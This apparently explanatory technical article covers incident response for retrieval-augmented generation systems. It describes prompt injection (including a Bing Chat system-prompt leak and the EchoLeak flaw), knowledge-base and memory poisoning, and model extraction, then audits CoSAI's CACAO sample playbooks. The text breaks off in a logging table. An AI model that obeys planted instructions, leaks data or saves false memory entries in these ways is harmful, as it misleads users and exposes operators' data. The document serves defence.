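# Incident response playbooks for prompt injection, memory and context poisoning, and model extraction in retrieval-augmented generation systems

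## Retrieval-augmented generation, the attacks on it, and incident response

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design for question-answering systems in which software fetches relevant text from a store of documents and gives it to a large language model along with the user's question. This lets the model use information that wasn't in its training data, such as this month's price list or yesterday's support tickets, without being retrained. Companies use RAG for customer support, internal file search and assistants that read email.

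The design also gives more people a way to influence the model, because much of the text in a RAG system comes from someone other than the operator, and any of it can change the output. An attacker can plant instructions in a document, add a false entry to the system's saved notes, or copy something private by asking many questions and combining the answers. Security teams handle such events through incident response, which means detecting an attack, limiting the damage and restoring the service. Many teams write down the steps for each kind of event in a playbook.

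### How a RAG system answers a question

Suppose a customer asks a kettle manufacturer's support assistant how long the warranty lasts. Before the assistant can answer such questions, the manufacturer assembles a knowledge base, which might hold manuals, warranty terms, notes by support staff and pages from retailers' websites. An indexing program splits each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program saves the chunks and their vectors in a vector index. The index is in effect a second copy of the documents, so deleting a manual from the file server does not by itself remove its chunks.

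When the question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector *q* of the same kind, and the index compares *q* with the vector *c* of each chunk. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little to do with each other. The system retrieves the few chunks with the highest scores. The score does not depend on whether a chunk is true or who wrote it.

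The application now puts together the model's input: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any memory (text the system saved from earlier conversations), the retrieved chunks and the customer's question. Markers may separate these parts, but the model receives them as one stream of text. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, states that current AI systems cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from user-provided input. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

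In the simplest system, the model outputs the answer, "two years". An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal. If the assistant is an agent, its output may instead be a request to look up an order, send an email or save a note to memory, and the surrounding software carries out the request.

### The attacks and where they enter

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. For example, a customer might tell the kettle assistant to drop its usual manner and answer everything in rhyme. OWASP reports that in February 2023, the Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its confidential system prompt, including the internal codename "Sydney".

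In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in outside content and waits for a model to read them. For example, a retailer's product page could contain invisible text asking any AI assistant to end its reply by recommending the retailer's tea. The user whose session is affected has only asked an ordinary question, so blocking that user's account would block a victim. Other attacks can be much more serious. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email put instructions into the assistant's input and send confidential data out through a link, without the recipient clicking anything. OWASP reports that the flaw affected no customers and that Microsoft has patched it.

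Context poisoning means planting lasting content that later reaches the model's input. In one form, knowledge-base poisoning, the attacker plants it in the documents the system searches. For example, somebody with edit rights to the support wiki writes that the warranty lasts ninety years, and the assistant repeats this to every customer who asks. The attack works only if the system scores the planted chunk as similar enough to a likely question to retrieve it. Context poisoning does not change the model, unlike training-data poisoning, which alters the model's parameters and may force the operator to retrain.

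The other route is memory poisoning, in which the false content sits in text that the system saved from past interactions. For example, an entry might falsely record that a customer wants every reply to mention descaling. Replies could then keep mentioning it for weeks after the conversation that created the entry.

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it many times and using the answers. A rival could send the kettle assistant a hundred thousand questions and train a small model on the replies. Knowledge-base extraction targets the documents instead. A hobbyist could ask about an unpublished repair manual one paragraph at a time until she has rebuilt the whole text. OWASP warns that even harmless-looking questions can expose records the user has no right to see if the link between an assistant and its documents lacks fine-grained access controls.

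| Attack | Where it enters | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's question | Usually nothing beyond the conversation |
| Indirect prompt injection | A retrieved chunk, or a page, email or file that a tool fetches | The outside content, which can work again at the next reading |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | The documents, before indexing | The document and its chunks in the vector index |
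| Memory poisoning | Text saved from an earlier interaction | The memory entry |
| Model extraction | The user's questions, in large numbers | A copy of the model in the attacker's hands |
| Knowledge-base extraction | The user's questions, aimed at private documents | The documents' text in the attacker's hands |

These attacks can be combined. A planted document may contain instructions as well as false information, so that it delivers an indirect prompt injection to everyone whose question retrieves it. If the assistant can write to its own memory, the instructions can make it save a false entry there. Responders then need to remove both the document and the memory entry, because the entry remains after the document is deleted, and the document can recreate the entry the next time a question retrieves it. An injection can also speed up knowledge-base extraction by making the model print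 its retrieved chunks in full.

Sources use these terms differently. OWASP calls the poisoning of a knowledge base "RAG poisoning". The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), a project under the standards body OASIS, reserves "context poisoning" for knowledge bases and lists memory poisoning separately. Using "context poisoning" for both suits a responder better, because both leave planted content that somebody has to find and remove. The meaning of "model extraction" varies too. The Coalition's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) also uses it for the theft of a model's weights, which can be an ordinary break-in that an ordinary playbook handles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI, with a focus on AI agents, and is taking comments until 18 December 2026.

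### The response cycle

Incident response long predates language models, and NIST's Special Publication 800-61 is one of its most widely used descriptions. The current edition, revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate laws or security policies. On a plausible reading, an injection attempt that had no effect on the model is an event worth reviewing, while one that made the kettle assistant reveal another customer's order history is an incident.

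The previous edition, from 2012, described the work as a cycle of four phases. During preparation, a team sets up its logs, backups and contacts. During detection and analysis, it notices that something is wrong and works out what. The third phase combines containment, eradication and recovery. Containment stops the incident from spreading, for instance by switching off the assistant's email tool. Eradication removes the cause, such as a planted document. Recovery restores the service and confirms that it works. In post-incident activity, the team draws lessons that it uses in the next round of preparation.

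Nelson and colleagues dropped the circular model because incidents had changed. In 2012 they were relatively rare, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and teams cannot wait until the end to learn from them. Revision 3 therefore organizes incident response under the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The Coalition for Secure AI applied each function to AI systems, and the examples below follow its list.

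| Function | Meaning | Phase in the 2012 cycle | Example for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, expectations and policy | Preparation | Decide who may put a new model into production |
| Identify | Understand current risks | Preparation | Keep an inventory of datasets, models and prompts |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Preparation | Limit access rights and check inputs |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Detection and analysis | Collect logs and watch them |
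| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Containment, eradication and recovery | Switch to a safe snapshot, slow down or block queries |
| Recover | Restore what the incident affected | Containment, eradication and recovery | Rebuild from a trusted baseline and test before reopening |

Of the six functions, only Detect, Respond and Recover are incident response itself. Govern, Identify and Protect are general risk management that response draws on. Lessons from all six can be added at any time to Improvement, a category within Identify. NIST lets organisations use whichever model suits them. The older verbs "contain" and "eradicate" are still useful for ordering the steps in a playbook, because Respond covers both, and with a poisoned knowledge base they are separate jobs that may fall to different people.

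Revision 3 also contains far less step-by-step instruction than its predecessor. Nelson and colleagues explain that the details change too often and vary too much for a single static publication to cover. They recommend that organisations document procedures for their most common incidents, and note that many do so in playbooks.

### What is different about attacks on AI systems

A conventional investigation often starts from malware, a stolen password or a network intrusion. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, point out that an attack on an AI system can involve none of these. When someone manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records it as a successful request. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 also said that the usual monitoring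 of networks, devices and identities may miss a prompt injection, and that isolating a single machine may not contain an AI agent with access to many connected services.

Outputs also vary between runs. The same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next, so failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it didn't happen. If an injection succeeds in one run out of five, five independent attempts to reproduce it will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators have to rely mainly on records of what the system received and produced.

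Most software flaws can be fixed with a patch, but no patch yet makes a model reliably separate instructions from data. A vendor can sometimes close a particular attack route, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The remedies that Meghnagi and colleagues list are a tighter system prompt, stricter filters, fewer access rights, further training or a newer model. Any of these can change the system's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the attack, so the team has to test ordinary questions as well as hostile ones before it reopens the service.

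### Published guidance and its priority

NIST intends to adapt SP 800-61 to AI. It is considering one part for attacks on AI systems and possibly a second for misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The split follows a proposal in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), which classes prompt injection, model theft and data poisoning as attacks. It classes one form of copying as misuse, training an uncensored version of a model on the original's outputs, so an extraction case could fall under either heading. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) covers AI agents that take significant actions without anyone's instruction, a definition that excludes actions an attacker directed.

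Two earlier documents come closer to what a RAG operator needs. OWASP published its guide on 28 July 2025 as a supplement to existing procedures, for security practitioners without deep knowledge of generative AI. After a general section on preparation, the guide covers attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers, with detection, containment, eradication, recovery and follow-up for each. It defines AI incidents broadly enough to include an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy with no attacker involved.

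The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) followed with its framework on 27 October 2025. The framework sorts AI incidents into types, adapts the response phases to them, and describes five common system designs, including a model with memory, a RAG system, and an AI agent that uses RAG. CoSAI also wrote sample playbooks in CACAO, a machine-readable OASIS format.

How much such playbooks matter compared with other work on AI security is a question that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, put to experts. Fourteen workshop participants rated candidate projects for importance, seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing initiatives. They combined the three as follows:

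cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third in the published list of the most cost-effective priorities. They had the fourth-highest raw score, but the list omits auditing protocols, which scored higher and already appear among the most important priorities. Playbooks averaged 11.5 for importance, on a scale from −10 to 100, and did not make the top ten. The highest-rated priority for importance, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets, averaged 46.9.

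The experts saw playbooks as moderately important and good value for the effort. The panels were small, and Gekker and colleagues recruited them partly through professional networks. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, although playbooks are not among the recommendations they identify as good for their own business. The playbook category covers every kind of AI incident, including the theft of a leading laboratory's model, so its ranking is only weak evidence about RAG systems. Gekker and colleagues found many separate efforts already under way and advise anyone starting another to review those first. They would most like to see playbooks for the different roles in the AI supply chain that teams have tested in exercises before adopting them widely.

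## How a CACAO playbook is written, and what the published AI samples lack

CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) is a format for storing incident response playbooks in JSON, a text format that both people and programs can read. Many teams instead write their playbooks as ordinary documents, which a responder follows by hand. With a CACAO file, software can check for missing steps, pass each task to the right person and carry out some tasks itself. One organisation can also send the file to another that uses different tools.

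The CACAO committee at OASIS first met in September 2019. Its page lists version 2.0, dated 27 November 2023, as its newest playbook specification. A smaller document, the Layout Extension, followed in April 2024. It standardises how programs draw a playbook on screen and does not change the playbook rules, according to OASIS's *CACAO Layout Extension v1.0 approved as a Committee Specification* (2024).

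*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, edited by Jordan and Thomson, warns that few shared playbooks will run unchanged in another organisation, because tools and access rights differ. It also allows playbooks that only describe a response in general terms, but even these must follow the format's rules for software to read them.

### The parts of a playbook file

A CACAO file can have six parts: metadata, a workflow, definitions of the people and systems involved, extensions for custom properties, data markings that restrict sharing, and digital signatures. Small playbooks usually need only the first three.

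The example below contains all nine mandatory metadata properties and two recommended ones, the playbook's types and activities. It comes from a playbook that the kettle manufacturer from the earlier examples uses to search for a planted warranty document. The workflow is empty for brevity. A real one needs at least a start step, an end step and either an action or a call to another playbook.

```json
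{
  "type": "playbook",
  "spec_version": "cacao-2.0",
  "id": "playbook--3f8a6b2d-17c5-4e09-9b74-d0e25c81fa36",
  "name": "Find a planted warranty document",
  "playbook_types": ["investigation"],
  "playbook_activities": ["identify-indicators"],
  "created_by": "identity--b25e90d7-c834-4f1a-8d63-47fa1e0b9c52",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "workflow_start": "start--6e41d9f8-2b70-4ac3-a51e-83c96d07b4ef",
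  "workflow": {}
}
```

The long codes are identifiers. Under section 10.10 of the specification, each consists of the object's type, two hyphens and a UUID. A UUID is a string of 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups, long enough that two organisations will practically never generate the same one by chance. Steps must use version 4 UUIDs, which are random. Two objects may not share a UUID, even if their types differ. `created_by` must refer to an identity record in STIX 2.1, an OASIS format for exchanging threat information. Both timestamps must give the seconds to exactly three decimal places.

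The workflow holds the steps. Each one names the step that comes next, so their order in the file does not matter. CACAO has eight step types:

| Step type | What it does | Possible use by the kettle manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| `start` | Opens the workflow | Begin after an alert about a false warranty answer |
| `action` | Runs one or more commands | Remove the false page from the support wiki |
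| `playbook-action` | Runs another playbook | Call the existing playbook for stolen passwords |
| `parallel` | Runs two or more branches and waits for all of them | Copy the logs while a colleague warns the support staff |
| `if-condition` | Runs a branch if a statement is true, and optionally another if it is false | Search the memory if the assistant has one |
| `while-condition` | Repeats a branch as long as a statement is true | Delete chunks while a search still finds the false sentence |
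| `switch-condition` | Chooses a branch by the value of a variable | Choose the containment by the attack's route |
| `end` | Closes the playbook or a branch | Close the case |

Only action steps contain commands. The specification defines twelve command types, several of which accept their content only in base64, an encoding that turns any file into letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Command type | Purpose | What the author supplies |
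|---|---|---|
| `manual` | A task for a person | Plain text, or base64 |
| `http-api` | A call to a web service | Method, address and HTTP version, such as `POST /v1/email-tool/disable HTTP/1.1` |
| `openc2-http` | An order to a security device in the OpenC2 language | A POST line and base64 content |
| `bash`, `powershell`, `ssh` | Shell commands | Plain text, or base64 for complex commands |
| `sigma`, `elastic`, `kestrel` | Log searches and threat hunts | A rule or query in base64 |
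| `yara` | A search for patterns in files | A rule in base64 |
| `jupyter` | A notebook that combines code and text | The notebook itself in base64 |
| `caldera-cmd` | A simulated attack | The simulation's ID, or its content in base64 |

Software can conform to CACAO without supporting all of these types, so a playbook that relies on notebooks may not run everywhere. An author who wants to share a playbook widely can write its tasks as `manual` commands and let the recipient automate them.

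A CACAO agent is the person or system that carries out a command, and a target is whatever the command acts on. OASIS gives the example of an orchestration program, the CACAO agent, that configures a firewall, the target. A CACAO agent can be an individual, a team, a whole organisation, a Linux machine or a web service, among other things. The playbook defines each of them once, and any number of steps can refer to the definition. In this fragment, an analyst searches the vector index for a suspicious sentence:

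```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__suspect_text__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The false sentence in the assistant's answer",
      "external": true
    }
  },
  "agent_definitions": {
    "individual--09ab74e2-5dc1-4863-b9f7-e16c3a80d25f": {
      "type": "individual",
      "name": "On-call analyst"
    }
  },
  "target_definitions": {
    "http-api--a1e6d40c-78f3-4b92-8c5d-36b0f9e7d218": {
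      "type": "http-api",
      "name": "Vector index",
      "address": { "dname": ["index.example.com"] }
    }
  },
  "workflow": {
    "action--d7c05b1f-e638-4294-8ba0-5f2d91c7e346": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Find the planted text",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "List every chunk that contains: __suspect_text__:value",
          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
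        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--09ab74e2-5dc1-4863-b9f7-e16c3a80d25f",
      "targets": ["http-api--a1e6d40c-78f3-4b92-8c5d-36b0f9e7d218"],
      "on_completion": "end--4c93e8a6-f02d-4b57-95c1-7ad80b6ef312"
    }
  }
}
```

The sentence changes from case to case, so the playbook keeps it in a variable. Under section 10.18, a variable's name begins and ends with two underscores, and a step that reads the variable adds `:value` to the name. If `external` is true, whoever starts the playbook supplies the first value. Numbers go in quotation marks, so a similarity threshold is `"0.85"`, not `0.85`. A variable can belong to the whole playbook or to one step. Jordan and Thomson also recommend variables for login details, to keep passwords out of a file that other people may receive.

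The metadata property `id` identifies a playbook, and `modified` identifies a particular version of it. Only the original creator may issue a new version under the same `id`. A company that adapts someone else's playbook must therefore give it a new `id` and put its own identity in `created_by`, and should list the original under `derived_from`. The creator can also revoke a playbook. Revocation is permanent and covers every earlier version.

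A signature lets the recipient check who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it since. This matters for a response playbook, because an altered one could tell a responder to delete the evidence. The signing program first adds a signature record, with details such as the signer and the algorithm, to the playbook. It then puts the JSON into a standard order and spacing, because two files with the same content can differ in both. Finally it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, and signs the hash with a private key:

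signature = base64url(sign(key, hash(canonical(playbook + signature record))))

Signing does not create a new version, so `modified` stays the same. A second party can countersign. Jordan and Thomson recommend algorithms that can withstand quantum computers. They also advise recipients to verify any certificate in the playbook, because an attacker who replaces the whole file could include their own certificate.

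The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) suggests in its *AI Incident Response Framework* that security architects be accountable for the playbook's structure and versions, security operations staff for the workflow steps, and IT operations for the login details. Product managers would have the final say on the scores for severity, impact and priority.

### Rules that authors break

An action step needs both `commands` and `agent`. These fields are easy to leave out because a name such as "Quarantine the document" already reads like an instruction. A person could act on the name alone, but software needs the fields to determine what to run and who or what should carry it out.

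Branches cause subtler errors. A `parallel`, `if-condition`, `while-condition` or `switch-condition` step works like a function call. It starts a branch, waits for it to reach its end step, and then moves on to its own next step. Each branch therefore needs its own end step, and any work common to all branches belongs after the step that started them. The CoSAI framework states that a playbook requires only one end step, but this is true only for playbooks without branches.

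A step can use `on_completion` to always continue to the same next step, or `on_success` and `on_failure` to continue to different steps depending on the result, but `on_completion` can't be combined with either of the others. If a step fails and has no `on_failure`, the software runs `workflow_exception`, an optional emergency step for the whole playbook. If that is missing too, the playbook doesn't define how to respond to the failure.

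Timeouts matter most for tasks that wait for a person. CACAO has a built-in timeout variable, `__ACTION_TIMEOUT__`, with a default of 60,000 milliseconds, or one minute. A playbook's author can assign it to a step or choose another limit. If the author sets no timeout, the limit depends on the software. One of the specification's examples allows a minute for a manual command to disconnect machines from the network. An analyst reading a long conversation and comparing it with the retrieved chunks will need far more. A four-hour review needs a `timeout` of 14,400,000 milliseconds, and its `on_failure` should lead to somebody who can take over.

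A playbook's type also determines what it must contain:

| Playbook type | Purpose | Mandatory activity |
|---|---|---|
| `detection` | Find a known kind of event | `match-indicator` |
| `investigation` | Find out what an event affected | `identify-indicators` |
| `mitigation` | Limit the damage while a full repair is not yet possible | `eliminate-risk` |
| `remediation` | Repair the damage and return to normal operation | `restore-capabilities` |
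| `notification` | Inform people | `compose-content` |
| `prevention` | Stop an expected event from happening | `configure-systems` |
| `attack` | Test the defences | `step-sequence` |
| `engagement` | Mislead or study an attacker | `prepare-engagement`, `execute-operation`, `analyze-engagement-results` |

Mitigation roughly corresponds to containment, and remediation to eradication and recovery. A playbook that switches off the kettle assistant's email tool, removes a planted document and turns the tool back on has both types, so it needs both `eliminate-risk` and `restore-capabilities`. At least one step must carry out each activity listed in the metadata, and the author can mark the relevant command with `playbook_activity`, as in the fragment above.

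Three optional scores are easy to confuse, because all of them run from 0 to 100:

- `severity` rates the seriousness of the situation that the playbook addresses, and 100 is the most serious.
- `priority` ranks the playbook against others, and 1 is the most urgent.
- `impact` rates the effect that running the playbook may have on the organisation.

A playbook that only searches logs could have an `impact` of 1 even if the attack is disastrous, while one that takes the assistant offline during the Christmas sales should score much higher. A responder who misreads `impact` as the damage from the attack may hesitate to run a harmless search, or may start a disruptive playbook without asking anyone.

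Some lists of permitted values, such as the eight step types, are closed, and authors may not add to them. Authors may add values to open lists, which include the playbook types, activities and command types, but Jordan and Thomson require them to use a similar existing term where there is one. A RAG team could thus add an activity called `replay-test`, since nothing on the list resembles it, but it should not add `restart-service` when `restore-capabilities` covers the same work.

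The specification's own examples break several of these rules. The first complete example, a search for invented malware called FuzzyPanda, has an action step without a CACAO agent and lists an activity that no step carries out. The switch example gives its version as "cacao-2.1", which is not on the committee's list. Its branches have no commands or CACAO agents, and they all refer to the same end step by a misspelled identifier. A web command example omits the HTTP method and version. Playbook authors should therefore copy from the property definitions and use the examples only as illustrations.

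### An audit of CoSAI's six samples

CoSAI's framework of October 2025 includes six sample playbooks. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* presents them as "Ready-to-Use Playbooks" in the CACAO standard. In OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the leaders of the group behind the framework said that it helps organisations "move from theory to practice". The samples cover the following attacks:

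| Sample | What it covers | Order of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | Manipulated data in a training set | Scan the data; have a person review the anomalies |
| Multi-channel prompt injection | Injection through user input, retrieved content or an AI agent's configuration | Scan for known attack patterns; determine the route; suspend the session, filter the document or disable the AI agent; alert the security team; log |
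| MINJA | Memory poisoning through ordinary conversations | Monitor the memory; isolate the session; alert; analyse the entries; delete or relabel them; log |
| Poison-RAG | False tags on items in a RAG system | Monitor new tags; remove the item from the index; alert; review the tags; rebuild the index; log |
| Cloud credential theft | An attacker tricks a server into revealing cloud login details | Detect unusual activity; isolate the server and disable its keys; alert; check permissions; check what data left; notify regulators and customers; log |
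| AgentPoison | Planted records in memory or a knowledge base that a trigger phrase activates | Monitor queries; isolate the records; alert; review them; clean the memory and the index; log |

The cloud sample accompanies a case study of the 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, which did not involve an attack on an AI model. The sample is useful to a company that runs its assistant in the cloud, but it has no steps for prompts, retrieved chunks or memory.

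None of the samples as published in the framework is a valid CACAO 2.0 playbook. The training-data sample comes fairly close. The other five share one home-made structure that only resembles CACAO:

| Requirement in CACAO 2.0 | Training-data sample | The other five samples |
|---|---|---|
| `spec_version` | Present | Missing |
| Identifiers with a type and a UUID | Types, but readable names in place of UUIDs | No UUIDs, and no types on the steps |
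| `created_by` points to an identity record | Right prefix, no UUID | The name of a team |
| Timestamps with milliseconds | Yes | No |
| Playbook type from the official list | `detection` | "incident-response" |
| Activities | Lists three, carries out two | None |
| Step types from the closed list | Yes | No: all five use "decision" |
| Link to the next step | `on_completion` | "next_step" |
| Commands in every action step | Yes, but one has the wrong type and format | None |
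| A CACAO agent for every action step | None | None |
| Variable values in quotation marks | One of two | No variables |

A program that follows the specification would stop at the first step of each of those five samples, because it looks for `on_completion` in the start step and finds "next_step", which CACAO does not define. The "decision" steps would also fail, because CACAO has a closed list of step types that does not include "decision". The samples' closest equivalent to a CACAO agent is the "implemented_by" property, which names a piece of software such as "Prompt Sanitizer". Only the first action in each sample has this property, so the later steps do not specify who should isolate a session or clean the memory.

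The type "incident-response" is a less clear-cut error, since the list of playbook types is open. But the samples cover detection, containment and repair, and the official list has a term for each. Anyone who searches a library for mitigation playbooks will also miss the samples because of the invented type, which has no mandatory activity that could reveal a missing step.

The training-data sample has smaller faults. It labels a command `jupyter-nb`, although the official list has `jupyter`, and it supplies a path to a notebook where CACAO expects the notebook itself. Its anomaly threshold is a bare 0.85, and no command uses either of the playbook's two variables. It lists `identify-indicators` as an activity but has no step for it. It also sets `impact` to 60, although the playbook only scans data and has a person review the result. That value probably reflects the damage from the poisoning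 instead of the effect of the playbook.

With the format corrected, several samples would still begin with a step that monitors memory or tags, in one case "continuously". A playbook cannot move past a step that never finishes. Monitoring belongs in the system that collects the organisation's logs and raises alerts, and an alert can then start the playbook.

The five response samples also leave out steps that the CoSAI framework itself recommends. They begin containment without first making forensic copies of the evidence, and they don't include reproducing the attack or running penetration tests after the repair. The Poison-RAG sample checks only tags, so the ninety-year warranty in the support wiki would pass if its tags looked ordinary.

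The published samples don't cover model extraction or knowledge-base extraction. The framework lists model theft and extraction among its incident types and names "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook that organisations should have, but a RAG operator has to write that playbook from scratch.

The samples are still useful as outlines. Each fits on about two pages, and most steps have a one-sentence description that a responder can follow without knowing CACAO. Some of the choices are good. The Poison-RAG sample includes a step to rebuild the vector index after the clean-up, which a team could easily forget, and the AgentPoison sample covers cleaning both the memory and the index. A team with no AI playbooks could use the samples in a discussion exercise, asking at each step who would do the work and with which tool. The answers would supply most of the missing CACAO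 agents and commands.

### Repairing one step

The prompt-injection sample has a step that chooses a response according to the injection's route. Without its display name, and with only the first of its three routes, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "is-injection-type": {
    "type": "decision",
    "conditions": {
      "user_input": "quarantine-session"
    }
  }
}
```

The other two entries have the same form. `web_context` leads to a step that filters the retrieved document, and `agent_config` leads to one that takes the AI agent offline. The step is clearly meant to branch on the route, which CACAO does with a `switch-condition`. Changing the step's type would not be enough, because it lists three possible answers without a variable to hold the answer, and no earlier step determines it. It also has no branch for an unknown route, which is likely early in an incident. All three branches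 lead to the same alert step, so none has its own end step.

The repaired version adds a step in which the security team identifies the route. It keeps the sample's three answers and adds a default:

```json
{
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__injection_route__": { "type": "string", "value": "unknown" }
  },
  "agent_definitions": {
    "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413": {
      "type": "group",
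      "name": "Security operations centre"
    }
  },
  "workflow": {
    "action--0b9e4f72-6c1d-4a85-b3e7-2f81d5a06c9e": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Identify the route",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Find out how the injected text reached the model. Answer user_input, web_context, agent_config or unknown.",
          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
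        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__injection_route__"],
      "timeout": 900000,
      "on_success": "switch-condition--c47a1d38-e520-4b6f-9d14-8e03b7f2a65c",
      "on_failure": "switch-condition--c47a1d38-e520-4b6f-9d14-8e03b7f2a65c"
    },
    "switch-condition--c47a1d38-e520-4b6f-9d14-8e03b7f2a65c": {
      "type": "switch-condition",
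      "name": "Choose the containment",
      "switch": "__injection_route__:value",
      "cases": {
        "user_input": "action--71f3a9c6-08de-4c52-a6b1-d94e27c50f8b",
        "web_context": "action--2ad68f1b-b407-4e93-9f52-60c8e1a37d4b",
        "agent_config": "action--f6078b3e-1dc4-4972-a85b-39d1e6c04f7a",
        "default": "action--ad914c60-5e72-4b3d-8f09-c12a7d86e53b"
      },
      "on_completion": "action--86d2e0f5-4b19-4c7a-b1f8-a5307ce94d62"
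    },
    "action--71f3a9c6-08de-4c52-a6b1-d94e27c50f8b": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Suspend the session",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Suspend the session named in the alert.",
          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "on_completion": "end--e82b5d04-7f96-43a1-8c3e-15a0d7b6f92c"
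    },
    "end--e82b5d04-7f96-43a1-8c3e-15a0d7b6f92c": { "type": "end" },
    "action--2ad68f1b-b407-4e93-9f52-60c8e1a37d4b": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Block the document",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Exclude the suspect document from retrieval.",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
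      "on_completion": "end--94c10e7d-3a5f-4d28-b706-f3e92b81a5c6"
    },
    "end--94c10e7d-3a5f-4d28-b706-f3e92b81a5c6": { "type": "end" },
    "action--f6078b3e-1dc4-4972-a85b-39d1e6c04f7a": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Disable the AI agent",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Take the affected AI agent offline.",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
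        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "on_completion": "end--38e5c2a9-d61b-40f7-9e83-b74f05a1c26d"
    },
    "end--38e5c2a9-d61b-40f7-9e83-b74f05a1c26d": { "type": "end" },
    "action--ad914c60-5e72-4b3d-8f09-c12a7d86e53b": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Disable all tools",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Switch off the assistant's tools until an analyst has identified the route.",
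          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "on_completion": "end--1c7fb685-92ae-4d01-a4d6-0e58c39b2f74"
    },
    "end--1c7fb685-92ae-4d01-a4d6-0e58c39b2f74": { "type": "end" }
  }
}
```

The team has 15 minutes to identify the route, and `out_args` returns its answer to the playbook. If nobody responds in time, the step fails and the variable keeps its initial value, "unknown". The playbook continues to the switch whether the step succeeds or fails. If the value is still "unknown", the switch takes the default branch, which contains a command for the team to turn off the assistant's tools. Since these commands are manual, somebody still has to be on duty. A company that wants protection when nobody is on duty could replace the default command with an `http-api` call and assign it to an orchestration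 program.

Each branch now reaches its own end step. The workflow then returns to the switch and continues once to the alert step, which the fragment refers to but does not include. The fragment is several times longer than the original sample, mostly because it adds the commands and CACAO agents that the sample left out. It is also much harder to read, so every step should have a `name`. A complete playbook for prompt injection would also need the mandatory metadata, the alert step and a step that saves the evidence before containment.

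## Logs, backups and controls to have in place before an incident

Responders can follow a playbook command such as "exclude the suspect document from retrieval" only if the index has a way to exclude one document and a log shows which one to exclude. An engineer may be able to build a missing exclusion control during the attack, but nobody can recreate last month's conversations if they weren't logged.

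The usual steps need the following. SIEM stands for security information and event management, the system that collects an organisation's logs and raises alerts.

| Playbook step | What must already exist |
|---|---|
| Receive an alert | Logs that reach the SIEM, and a record of normal use to compare them with |
| Identify the attack's route | The model's full input, with the origin of each part |
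| Save the evidence | Storage that neither the attacker nor the assistant can alter |
| Contain the attack | A tested switch, and somebody with permission to use it |
| Find other victims | A log that links each chunk and memory entry to the answers that used it |
| Remove the cause | A record of who added the text, and when |
| Restore the service | A copy of the index, memory and settings from before the attack |
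| Check the repair | A saved set of ordinary questions with good answers |

### What to log for each answer

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve fields to log. Nine of them help to reconstruct a single incident:

| Field | Question an investigator cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Did the false warranty answer come before or after the edit to the wiki? |
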